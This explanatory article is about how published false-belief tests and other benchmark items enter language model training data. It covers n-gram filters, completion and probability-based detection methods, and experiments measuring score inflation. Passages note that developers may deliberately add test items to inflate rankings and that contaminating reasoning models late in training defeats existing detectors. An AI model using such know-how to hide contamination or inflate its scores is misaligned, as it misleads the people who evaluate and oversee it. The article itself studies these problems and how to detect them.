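# Why published theory-of-mind tests become training data for language models

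## False-belief tests and the rule that a test must be unseen

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. Psychologists have studied it in children since the early 1980s, chiefly with false-belief tests. Each test is a short story in which a character believes something untrue, followed by a question about what that character thinks or will do. More recently, computer scientists have given the same stories to language models, which are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models are trained on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. Psychologists' papers containing the stories are also on the web, so a model's training data may include a test before anyone gives it to the model.

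In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back and wants her marble. Where will she look? The correct answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the marble move. Someone who goes by where the marble is, and ignores what Sally believes, will say the box. Psychologists call this design *unexpected transfer*.

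The other classic design, *unexpected contents*, uses a misleading container. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe an opaque bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. If a woman who has never opened the bag reads the label, she will think it holds chocolate. A test-taker who answers that she thinks it holds popcorn has ignored her belief. A story of either kind, with its question and correct answer, is one test item, and a benchmark is a fixed collection of items with a scoring rule.

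The belief has to be false because, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others pointed out in the 1970s, people can often predict what somebody will do from the facts of the situation, without considering what that person believes. In an example from Bloom and German (2000), someone is searching for food and the chocolate is in the basket. "He will look in the basket" is a good guess even if the guesser has no notion of what the searcher believes. Predictions based on the facts and predictions based on the searcher's belief differ only when that belief is false.

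### The tests in child psychology

In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff raised the question of whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), primatologists answered no and set the question aside, but child psychologists took it up. In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first unexpected-transfer test, in which a boy called Maxi goes out and his chocolate is moved while he is away. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the children aged three to four got both of two such stories right, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, because when the four-to-six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of cases.

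Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith introduced Sally and Anne in 1985 to compare autistic children with others. In 1987, Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer published the unexpected-contents test in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*. Their version uses a tube of Smarties, a British sweet. The child says there are Smarties in the tube. The experimenter opens it to show pencils, closes it again, and asks what the child had thought was inside. *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) reports that about 70% of three-year-olds say "Pencils".

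*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 such studies and found that children's performance followed the same course nearly everywhere. At 30 months children got more than 80% of the questions wrong. At 44 months they got half of them right, and from about their fourth birthday they did reliably better than chance. Nearly all the questions offered two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. The youngest children did far worse because they kept naming the place where the chocolate really was. The type of story, whether about a moved object or a misleading container, made no detectable difference. Neither did whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say.

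Psychologists took a pass to mean that the child understands that people act on their beliefs, even false ones. Wellman and colleagues note that the false-belief test came to serve as a marker for understanding minds in general. Some researchers always disputed that reading. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer had checked whether three-year-olds fail because they forget the facts, misread the question or do not know what such a tube normally contains. Barreau and Morton attributed failure to memory. Children in their study were better at remembering what they had thought was in the tube when the contents were tipped, unseen, into a bag before being shown to them. Others claim that infants already understand false beliefs, though according to OECS most researchers in the field still doubt this. The meta-analysis supports the original reading on the age trend: easier versions raised scores, but children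 still went from below chance to above it as they got older. The inference is weaker for language models. Hu and colleagues object to concluding from a pass on Sally-Anne that a model attributes false beliefs, and from this that it has a theory of mind. Researchers have argued over these steps since they reported the first high scores from language models in 2023.

In their meta-analysis, Wellman and colleagues also checked whether the year of publication affected scores, because striking first findings often shrink once later experimenters tighten their methods. Early and late studies had virtually identical results, as one would expect when the test-takers cannot read. A three-year-old in 1997 knew no more about the 1983 paper than a three-year-old in 1983 did, so psychologists could publish their stories with the answers and keep using them for years. Researchers cannot assume the same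 of a language model, because its training data may include the published stories and answers.

### Training a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training is the process that sets them. It begins with pre-training. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, it reduces

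L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it on the strength of the tokens before it, and the sum runs over the whole text. A paper that tells the Sally-Anne story and adds that she will look in the basket therefore makes "basket" a little more probable after stories like that one. The formula treats a novel, a forum post and the methods section of a psychology paper alike.

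*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its training data. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter stage then used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and a third stage trained the models to handle long documents.

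Post-training turns the pretrained model into one that answers questions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) briefly defines the usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of prompts and good responses, still by predicting the next token. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and shifts the model towards the chosen one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, these are scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When an answer is either right or wrong, as in mathematics, a fixed rule can score it.

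A false-belief item could be used in any of these training steps. It can appear on a web page or be turned into a prompt with an example answer. It would also suit reinforcement learning, because its answer is a single word that a simple program can check.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

An old rule in machine learning is to train a system on one set of data and test it on another. A program that only stored every training question with its answer would score 100% on those questions and be useless on any others. A test is meant to estimate how a system will do on new cases, and only unseen items can provide that estimate.

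Breaking the rule can cause a large error. If a model can solve a share *a* of a benchmark's items without memorised answers, and has memorised the answers to a random share *c* of all the items, it will score *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. With *a* at 60% and *c* at 50%, it scores 80%, and a reader who sees only that score cannot work out the 60%.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. In *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023) define it instead as the lack of a verifiable split between training and test data. Under this definition, a test can count as contaminated even if none of its items have leaked. This describes the position of most outside researchers. Ma and colleagues point out that training data may contain the psychology papers themselves, that many studies of language models reused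 the published stories with little or no change, and that researchers can't check for overlap without access to the training data, which they don't have. Developers often withhold this data even when they publish a model's parameters so that anyone can run it.

Publishing training data helps, but checking it for test items is still hard. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only a 1% sample of its pre-training data, which was still about 260 gigabytes of text. In the reinforcement learning data, they found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team, which reports ZebraLogic scores for its own models, had filtered its data for test items and has since fixed the error. Because this finding concerns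 logic puzzles, it doesn't show how many false-belief items are in any model's data. Still, if a team that wants its work inspected can miss about half a test, an assurance from a developer who publishes nothing is weak evidence. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, nobody has yet tried strictly separating test items from training data and verified the separation on open data.

### Three ways to a higher score

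A new model may answer more false-belief items correctly than its predecessor because its training data included the stories and their answers, and it reproduces those answers. If Sally is changed to a man named Tomás, the marble to a passport and the basket to a drawer, recall of the old wording alone should no longer work.

The model may instead have learned the pattern of the test. In story after story, an object is moved while its owner is away, and the right answer is the object's original location. A model that always names the original location will therefore be right about Tomás too. It will be wrong if Tomás watches the move through a window, because then he knows where his passport is. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term shallow generalisation for gains that extend to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their complaint that earlier work on contamination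 often looked only for memorisation seems fair. A researcher can detect memorisation by holding back half of the items and comparing scores on the two halves, but a learned pattern raises both scores.

The remaining possibility is that the model has acquired the ability to keep track of what each character has seen and heard. That ability should carry over to the window, to other tests, and to conversations that look nothing like a test. It is hard to separate from pattern learning, since a rule such as "name the place where the character last saw the thing" already comes close to tracking beliefs in stories like these. Researchers can measure how far a gain carries over, but it is harder to say whether even a gain that carried over everywhere would reveal the computation behind it.

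The problem also affects children to some extent. When Barreau and Morton repeated their procedure a week later with different things hidden in the containers, the children did better, as the researchers had predicted from their theory of memory. The improvement alone does not show whether a child had remembered the trick or understood something new about beliefs.

### The cycle as a claim

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them, as happens when most adults take the Sally-Anne test. Many people who follow these tests suspect a cycle behind saturation. Researchers publish a test, its items enter the training data of the next models, those models pass, and researchers publish a harder test. Hu and colleagues describe part of this as "training away", in which a developer keeps updating a model on new test items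 and the model looks more sophisticated but still solves such problems in the same way. They also note that models and benchmarks keep multiplying without any agreement on whether the models have a theory of mind. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, likewise found that later studies often challenge the conclusions of earlier ones. None of this establishes that models pass because they trained on the tests. Researchers would also keep writing harder tests if models were really getting better at working out what people believe. Distinguishing the two explanations requires finding out whether the items were in the training data and how much they raised the score.

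## How published items enter training data and how this is detected

Most developers withhold their training data. To infer whether it contains a false-belief story, researchers have to look at where copies of the story have appeared, or prompt the model with part of the story and see how it responds.

### Routes from a published test to a model

Theory-of-mind tests enter training data most directly through psychology papers. The methods section usually gives the full story and the right answer, other authors retell it, and the software that gathers web pages for training collects any copies it can reach. In February 2023, the scientist and author Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in Communications of the ACM that this had happened to the classic tests many times. Michal Kosinski, a Stanford business professor, had just reported that OpenAI's model GPT-3 could solve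 false-belief problems. Marcus and Davis guessed that he had drawn on the 1983 paper by Wimmer and Perner and the 1987 paper by Perner, Leekam and Wimmer. Scientific articles had cited these two papers more than 11,000 times. At least seven English-language Wikipedia articles discussed the experiments, including those on empathy and egocentric bias, and GPT-3's training data included Wikipedia. The model could also describe the experiments in detail when asked about them by name.

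Marcus and Davis inferred exposure from how famous the tests are, without searching any training data. The citation count slightly overstates their case, because many papers that cite a test don't retell it. Still, seven Wikipedia articles are enough to make the conclusion hard to doubt for the classic stories. The argument applies much less to a 2024 dataset that few people have discussed. Marcus and Davis also described an experiment to show whether the exposure mattered, which would remove every reference to false-belief experiments from GPT-3's training data, retrain the model and check whether it still passed. They did not expect anyone to run it.

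The evidence is thinner for textbooks and blog posts. Marcus and Davis write that the experiments appear in countless textbooks on psychology and child development. This is surely true, but a textbook reaches a model only if the developer has a digital copy, and developers rarely list the books they train on. Blog posts are open to any web crawler. Critics of language models often post the questions that a model got wrong, and Marcus and Davis say that what they publish often ends up in training data, though they name no case that they traced.

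Papers about contamination also add copies of test items. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote the 2,860 multiple-choice items in *ToMBench* from scratch because they feared that models had already seen the older tests. Their appendix on contamination prints the Sally-Anne story with its answer, next to two versions written by language models. The paper is free to read online, so a web crawler can collect three more copies.

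Dataset repositories are a more efficient route into training data than prose. Researchers usually post a benchmark's items on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, in files that pair each story with its question and answer. The best evidence that such material gets into training data comes from mathematics. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) searched the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, for problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. Of the 346 problems long enough to check, 183 had a 15-word stretch from their middle somewhere in the data, typically three times. In a large collection of ordinary web text, the share was only 8.1%. Most of the copies were therefore in data selected for its mathematical content. A false-belief benchmark could get into data selected for reasoning in the same way, though Anand's search did not cover that.

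A case from July 2026 shows how test questions in a repository can accidentally end up reworded and translated in training data. A German consortium had released Soofi S, a language model with public training data, and outside readers soon found questions from the science benchmark GPQA in that data. The consortium confirmed the finding in a revised technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). It had built a synthetic (software-written) training set by paraphrasing the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks in English and German. This was meant to teach the model the format of such questions, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). GPQA has no training portion, but its entire test set is on Hugging Face under the site's default label, "train". The consortium's software chose data by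 label, so it paraphrased the test questions and included machine translations into German. The same mistake brought in three more benchmarks, none of which the consortium used to evaluate its model.

Nobody noticed the paraphrased questions during training. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the benchmark, rose from 32.3 to 43.4 without a jump when they were introduced. Over the same period, its scores also rose by 9.0 points on a set of science and mathematics questions and by 18.3 points on a programming test. The consortium describes the GPQA gain as slow inflation that looks just like real improvement. It doesn't report training a second model without the paraphrased questions, so it is unknown how many of the 11 points came from them. One project member told The Decoder that the incident shows the value of openness, since outsiders could find the error only because the data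 was public.

Researchers also reword and translate existing theory-of-mind items to make new tests. For *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) took 300 stories or dialogues from each of three English benchmarks, replaced the characters' names with "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, translated everything into Chinese, German, French and Japanese, and published the result. For *MuSeToM*, Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026) turned 220 stories from two other benchmarks into 2,415 new items about what a character should conclude from a smell, a sound or a taste. The old stories are now public in these new wordings, but it is unknown whether any developer has trained on them.

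The last way items can enter training data is through testing itself. A closed model runs only on its company's computers, so a researcher must send the items to that company to test it. Chen and colleagues sent theirs to OpenAI twice, once to test its models and once to have GPT-4 translate the items from Chinese into English. They argue that the translation leaked nothing because they withheld the correct answers. This is only partly reassuring, since the story and question make up most of an item and a capable model or a paid annotator could supply the answer. There is good evidence that researchers send items to companies this way, but these papers offer none that a company has trained on them. Whether a company does so depends on its terms and on whether it follows them. Marcus and Davis asked developers to let users mark a prompt as a test item that must stay out of training.

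Test items can enter training data by accident through any of these routes. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that some developers may also add them deliberately to climb the rankings.

### What an n-gram filter catches

The usual defence is to remove any training document that shares an n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words, with the test items. The developer's software ignores capitals and punctuation when it looks for matches. A common choice for *n* is 13. Much shorter runs are often stock phrases, which don't show that a particular test item has leaked. Anand, for example, counted 6,519 occurrences of "Express your answer as a common fraction" in OLMo 2's training data.

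To see what a 13-word filter does, take Sally and Anne in these words:

> Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back and wants her marble. Where will she look?

The story has 33 words, so it contains 33 − 13 + 1 = 21 different runs of 13 words. A document that copies the story will match all of them, and the filter will remove it. Now suppose that someone changes only the people and the things:

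> Tomás puts a passport in his drawer and leaves the room. While he is out, Inês moves the passport to a suitcase. Tomás comes back and wants his passport. Where will he look?

Any reader can see where this came from. But the longest run of words that it shares with the original is "and leaves the room while", which is five words long, so it passes the filter. With new phrasing as well, even that disappears:

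> Before his shift, Tomás locked his passport in the desk drawer. His sister needed the drawer for her files, so she put the passport in a suitcase while he was at work. Tomás has a flight that evening. Where does he go first to get his passport?

This story shares no two consecutive words with the original in the psychology paper. The answer is the drawer for the same reason that Sally's answer is the basket, and a model can learn the pattern from either story.

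A semantic duplicate is a training example with the same content or solution as a test item but different wording. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data for semantic duplicates as well as exact copies. Software can find candidates by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It is hard to set a similarity threshold for false-belief items, though, because all false-belief stories resemble one another, and novels in which a character looks for a letter that someone else has burned resemble them too. A developer who removed all such texts would lose much of what people have written about mistaken beliefs, and models should arguably learn about mistaken beliefs from that writing.

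The Soofi consortium's repair has the same problem. The consortium now checks each benchmark against a list of which portions are really for training, which addresses the cause of the GPQA error. It also screens its training data for n-gram overlap with its test questions. That screening might well have missed the questions involved in the error, because the consortium's own software had paraphrased them and translated many into German.

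### Asking the model to finish the item

Researchers who can't see a model's training data can still test whether the model has memorized a benchmark item. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu, 2024) describes one way to do this. The researcher splits the item in two and writes two prompts. The first names the benchmark, gives the first part of the item and asks the model to continue exactly as the dataset does. The second gives the same part without naming the benchmark. If naming the benchmark brings the continuation closer to the real text, the model has probably seen that text. A common measure of closeness is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and converts its length into a score between 0 and 1. The test needs only the model's written replies, so it works on closed models.

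The test also gives false alarms. A model that never saw the Sally item in training can complete "Where will Sally look for her" with "marble" if the story in the prompt mentions one. Anand measured how often such matches happen using a simpler version of the test, in which the model continues a problem from its opening text. A continuation counted as a match if it scored at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the seven models he tested, matched 31.5% of the problems with eight words or fewer left and 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left. The five models from outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family matched none of the problems with at least 25 words left.

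Anand then ran the test on 60 competition problems from 2025 and 2026, half of which were published after all the models were released. When the models saw 80% of each problem, they completed 8.6% of the problems word for word. They still completed 6.2% of the 2026 problems, which none of them can have trained on. Problems in this competition tend to end with a short request such as "Find m+n", so there was often little left to guess. When the models saw 60% or less of each problem, exact matches on the new problems fell to zero. Anand recommends showing models no more than 60% of a problem and leaving at least 15 words for them to complete. He had expected stock phrases to explain at least 30% of the matches on MATH-500, but they explained only 21%. Usually the models could infer the ending from the beginning of the particular problem.

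If models from several unrelated developers correctly complete the text of a problem, the ending was probably predictable, but if only one does, the problem was probably in its training data. Correcting for predictable endings in this way reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's matches from 22.6% of MATH-500 to 11.4%, and those of models from other families to between 0.6% and 1.6%. Qwen2.5's training data therefore probably did include part of the benchmark, but only about half as much as the uncorrected figure suggests.

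A clean result is less informative than a positive one. Earlier work that Anand cites found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained that model further to make one of its reasoning models. On Anand's test, the newer model recalled almost nothing that other models did not also recall. It may have kept the benefit of having seen the problems but lost the ability to recite them. Anand calls this result consistent with a missed case of contamination, not proof of one, because nobody has shown that the benefit survived.

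### The checks on theory-of-mind tests

While preparing *ToMBench*, Chen and colleagues ran a simple check. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, for an example of a Sally-Anne test and its answer. Both produced the familiar story and gave the basket as the answer. The prompt supplied the two names but not the marble, the basket or the box, so one reply from each model is enough to establish that those details came from training.

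Neither model recited the text that Chen and colleagues print as the original, though. The longest run of words either reply shares with it is the closing question and its label, eight words in all, so a filter that looks for 13-word matches would miss both replies. A psychology student could write much the same thing from memory, so the check doesn't show which source the models learned from or how often it appeared in their training data. It does show how easily a language model can write new false-belief items on request. A developer who has one model write practice questions for the next could therefore add the Sally and Anne story to the training data without downloading any test.

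Chen and colleagues also suggest that exposure to old items helps with new ones. GPT-4 did better than the graduate students in their human comparison group on the false-belief part of the benchmark, but worse overall. They attribute its false-belief result to the many existing false-belief stories and the fixed template these stories follow. This fits the second of the three explanations for a rising score, learning the pattern of the test, but they did not test it against the other two.

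*XToM* supplies actual counts. Chan, Yim and colleagues tested two models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the benchmarks from which they had taken their stories. In one check, they asked 100 times for an example from the named benchmark with its answer. In the other, they gave the model the first sentence of a real item and asked for the second sentence exactly as it stands in the dataset, for 100 different stories. People then compared the replies with the real items. For two of the benchmarks, FANToM and NegotiationToM, they found no match at all in any language. For ToMi, a collection of computer-generated false-belief stories from 2019, they found these numbers of matches out of 100:

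| Language of the prompt | DeepSeek R1, asked for an example | DeepSeek R1, given the first sentence | GPT-4o, asked for an example | GPT-4o, given the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 10 | 36 | 12 |
| Chinese | 33 | 4 | 34 | 10 |
| German | 23 | 0 | 25 | 2 |
| French | 25 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Japanese | 18 | 0 | 13 | 8 |

The higher counts, from asking for an example, are less informative. Chan, Yim and colleagues say that some replies matched ToMi's story patterns and others matched actual items, but the counts combine the two. A model that has seen the Sally-Anne test and a description of ToMi could produce the pattern without having seen ToMi's stories. Supplying a story's first sentence and asking for the second is a stricter test, but ToMi stories average only about 51 words, so each sentence is short and Anand's warning about short remainders applies. There was no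 control, such as a set of new stories written to ToMi's template, to show how often the models guess a second sentence they cannot have seen. DeepSeek R1's drop from ten matches in English to none in German looks more like memory of an English text than guessing, because an obvious next sentence should be about as obvious in German. But a translated sentence has several correct wordings, which would also lower the count. The results make it likely that both models had seen some of ToMi, but they don't support an estimate of how much.

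The zeros are harder to interpret than Chan, Yim and colleagues suggest. They conclude that contamination may not be a primary concern for their benchmark and that their results are reliable. However, FANToM's conversations average about 636 words and NegotiationToM's about 139, and a model may have trained on a long dialogue without being able to reproduce a line of it. Chan, Chung and colleagues later used the same two checks for *MuSeToM*, again with 100 trials for each dataset, model and method. They found no matches for either of their source benchmarks, BigToM and OpenToM, but acknowledge that this cannot rule out contamination. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) relies partly on public datasets and states that it could not verify whether these were contaminated.

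Multiple-choice benchmarks like *ToMBench* allow one more check that needs only a model's replies. The researcher hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to fill it in. A model that understands the story can work out the right answer but not which wrong answers the test writers invented, so a word-for-word guess is a good sign of exposure. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies a check of this type, called TS-Guessing, to six leading models through their public interfaces. The check is useless for Sally-Anne because the only wrong option, the box, is easy to guess.

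### Using the probabilities

Researchers who can see the probability a model gives to each token can test for contamination more precisely. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Yonatan Oren, Nicole Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses the order of the items in a benchmark's file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not give it a higher probability than any other order. A model that trained on the file may do so, because during training it predicted each item just after the one before it.

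The test goes like this. The researcher joins the items in their published order and adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens. This gives a single number for the whole text. The researcher then shuffles the items, computes the number again and repeats this for *m* random shuffles. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model has not seen the file, is

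p = (1 + b) / (1 + m),

where b is the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the published order. Say there are 19 shuffles and the published order beats every one. Then b = 0 and p = 1/20 = 0.05, since an order with nothing special about it would come first out of 20 one time in 20. If two shuffles do as well or better, p = 3/20 = 0.15, and the result could easily be luck. With 99 shuffles the lowest possible value is 0.01. The benchmark also has to be big enough. Three items have only six possible orders, so the published one has a one-in-six chance of coming first whatever the model trained on.

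Unlike the completion test, this one has a known false-alarm rate. It can't be applied to a single famous story, however, because one item has no order. It also misses benchmarks whose items the developer shuffled before training, items that entered the training data separately from different web pages, and reworded copies that didn't keep the original order. If the published order follows a plan, such as easy questions first, a model may assign it a higher probability without having seen it.

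*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, by Weijia Shi, Anirudh Ajith and colleagues (2024), introduced a test that works on one text at a time. It is called Min-K% Prob, and the idea behind it is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very surprising, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. The researcher finds the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

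Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over only those least probable tokens and E is how many of them there are. For a text of ten tokens with K = 20, E is 2. If the two least probable tokens had probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, their natural logarithms are −2.30 and −3.00 and the score is −2.65. If they had probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005, the score is −7.25. The higher score, the one closer to zero, suggests a text that the model has seen. Leaving out the other eight tokens keeps easy words like "the" and "in" from drowning the signal.

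To set a cut-off for the score, the researcher needs some texts that the model has certainly seen and some that it certainly has not. People often use old texts for the first group and recent ones for the second, which is risky because old and recent texts also differ in other ways. According to work that Anand reviews, methods of this kind do little better than chance once the two groups are otherwise alike. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), a study of Arabic texts, notes that these signals can be weak in modern models and that small changes of wording can alter the result. The methods seem especially unreliable for false-belief stories, because a model trained on a thousand stories about moved objects will give few words a low probability even in a newly written one. Both probability methods also require the model's probabilities for a text the researcher chooses,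 which companies with closed models often don't provide.

Newer training methods make detection harder still. Developers train reasoning models on chains of intermediate steps like those the models write before answering. They don't release these chains, so detectors generally have only the question and answer to work with. Wang, Li and colleagues deliberately contaminated advanced reasoning models with test questions and worked-out reasoning as the last step of training, and existing detectors then did about as well as guessing. When they contaminated models during supervised fine-tuning and then applied a short period of reinforcement learning, the traces that detectors rely on became hard to find. Many current models go through reinforcement learning near the end of training, so failing to detect contamination in one of them is weaker evidence that it is uncontaminated than the same result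 for a model from 2023.

### Searching the data itself

Where the training data is public, researchers can search it directly instead of guessing what a model remembers. An index of the whole collection lets them quickly count how often any string of words occurs. Anand did this for MATH-500 with a tool called infini-gram. As with a filter, the length of the string matters, because a 15-word string can occasionally match by chance, while a 25-word string hardly ever will. Only 219 of the 500 problems were long enough to provide 25 words from their middle, and 77 of those (35.2%) were in OLMo 2's data.

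Anand also used the search to check the completion test. No index of Olmo 3's data existed, so he used OLMo 2's data and the ordinary web text as a guide to what Olmo 3 might have seen. Olmo 3 completed 16 of the 163 problems he found in neither collection, but only 1 of the 28 he found in the web text. If the completions had come from memory, Olmo 3 should have completed a clearly higher share of the problems found in the web text. The numbers are small and the two models' data don't match exactly, but the results support his view that Olmo 3 was mostly predicting the endings.

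The same kind of search would work for the classic false-belief tests. Researchers could replace Marcus and Davis's inference with a count of the documents in an open collection that mention Sally, a marble and a basket within a few sentences of each other. A search for exact words would still miss the version about Tomás and his passport. Finding that version requires the slower comparison of meanings, and then a person has to decide which candidates are the same problem. The count also wouldn't apply to GPT-3 or GPT-4, whose results on these tests began the dispute, because OpenAI has not released their training data.

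## What a model gains from training on test items

Researchers can measure how much training on test items raises a model's score by training one copy of the model with the items and another without them, then comparing their scores. Finding an item in the training data does not alone show the size of this gain. Spiesberger and colleagues compared models this way using programming exercises, logic puzzles and murder mysteries. Other groups have trained models on theory-of-mind items, and they disagree about what the models learned.

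### Reworded test items in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues count both reworded test items and more general problems with the same solution as semantic duplicates. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of beginners' Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning lists within lists into one plain list. Olmo 3's training data contained a different program that does the same job.

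For each test item, the researchers used embeddings to find the most similar 0.1% of texts in each part of the training data. They took 100 of those texts and had a language model judge whether each was a duplicate of the item. Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the items from CodeForces, a set of problems from programming competitions.

They regard these shares as minimums, because they searched only a sample of the pre-training data and the judge missed some duplicates they had labelled by hand. But the judge also accepted as duplicates up to 5.5% of the pairs they had labelled as different. With 100 candidates per item, that error rate would give nearly every item at least one false match. A stronger model re-checked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of the errors. The MBPP result still holds, because for about 90% of the items the closest text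 was already a duplicate. For CodeForces that share was only 28.4%, so the 75.9% figure is less certain.

They also ran several developers' published filters on the duplicates they had found. GPT-3's filter, which looks for 13-word overlaps, removed 6.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP ones. The Olmo team's filter did about the same. All the methods together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones. An MBPP exercise can be a single sentence, so a reworded duplicate may leave a filter almost nothing to match.

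### Training on half of a benchmark

To test how training on duplicates affects scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies of the items in one half or semantic duplicates they had generated from them, then tested it on the original items from both halves. Memorising answers would raise the score only on the half used for training, while learning a pattern would raise it on both. As a control, they also tested whether the gain extended to a different benchmark from the same field. Each training item came with a worked solution by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model.

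One of the benchmarks, MuSR, consists of long stories with a question at the end. Only one of its three parts, object placement, is about what characters believe. Spiesberger and colleagues left that part out because the published data lacked the detail needed to generate duplicates. They used the 250 murder mysteries, in which the model has to pick the killer from two suspects. Their largest result therefore concerns means, motive and opportunity, and applies to false-belief tests only by analogy.

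The table shows the scores in per cent. The duplicates are the most heavily altered version for MuSR and simple paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies, seen half | Exact copies, unseen half | Duplicates, seen half | Duplicates, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR murder mysteries | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
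| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

The model did just as well on MuSR mysteries it had not seen as on those it had, so practice on 125 fresh mysteries from the same generator would probably have helped as much as the leaked ones did. Some of the gain may also come from imitating Claude's way of solving them, since a better teacher raised the scores further. To test whether merely similar text would also help, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned on the texts in Olmo 3's data that were closest to MuSR, which barely changed the score. But the closest text had a similarity of only about 0.4 on a scale where 1 means identical, so this check does little to rule out a gain from more similar text.

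The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, and Olmo 3's score on it stayed flat. The model had scored 28% before this training, when guessing would get about 24%. As Spiesberger and colleagues say, a test that a model can barely do is unlikely to show a modest improvement, so the flat score is weak evidence that the gain was shallow.

The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret for a different reason. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data already contained about half of the benchmark, so the "unseen" half was not actually unseen. The Olmo team's model scored 28.4% before reinforcement learning and 32.9% after it. If it had memorised the answers to half the items, it would have scored about 64%.

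On MBPP, the duplicates raised scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points. They also raised the score on the control, the Python benchmark HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Seeing several different solutions to each exercise seems to have made the model somewhat better at writing short programs, which goes beyond shallow generalisation. With exact copies, the HumanEval score instead fell to 49.2%.

### A realistic amount of contamination

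In those experiments the model trained on little besides the duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second set with a more realistic mixture. Among the 0.1% of texts closest to each MBPP item, 40% were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each item. They used the same rate, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries.

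After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models beat the clean ones on the unseen mysteries by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for its Qwen3.5-9B. The Olmo 3 result is the least convincing because the two versions were level after five passes, and more than half of the final gap comes from the clean version then losing 6.4 points. In the Qwen models, the gap was already clear after five passes.

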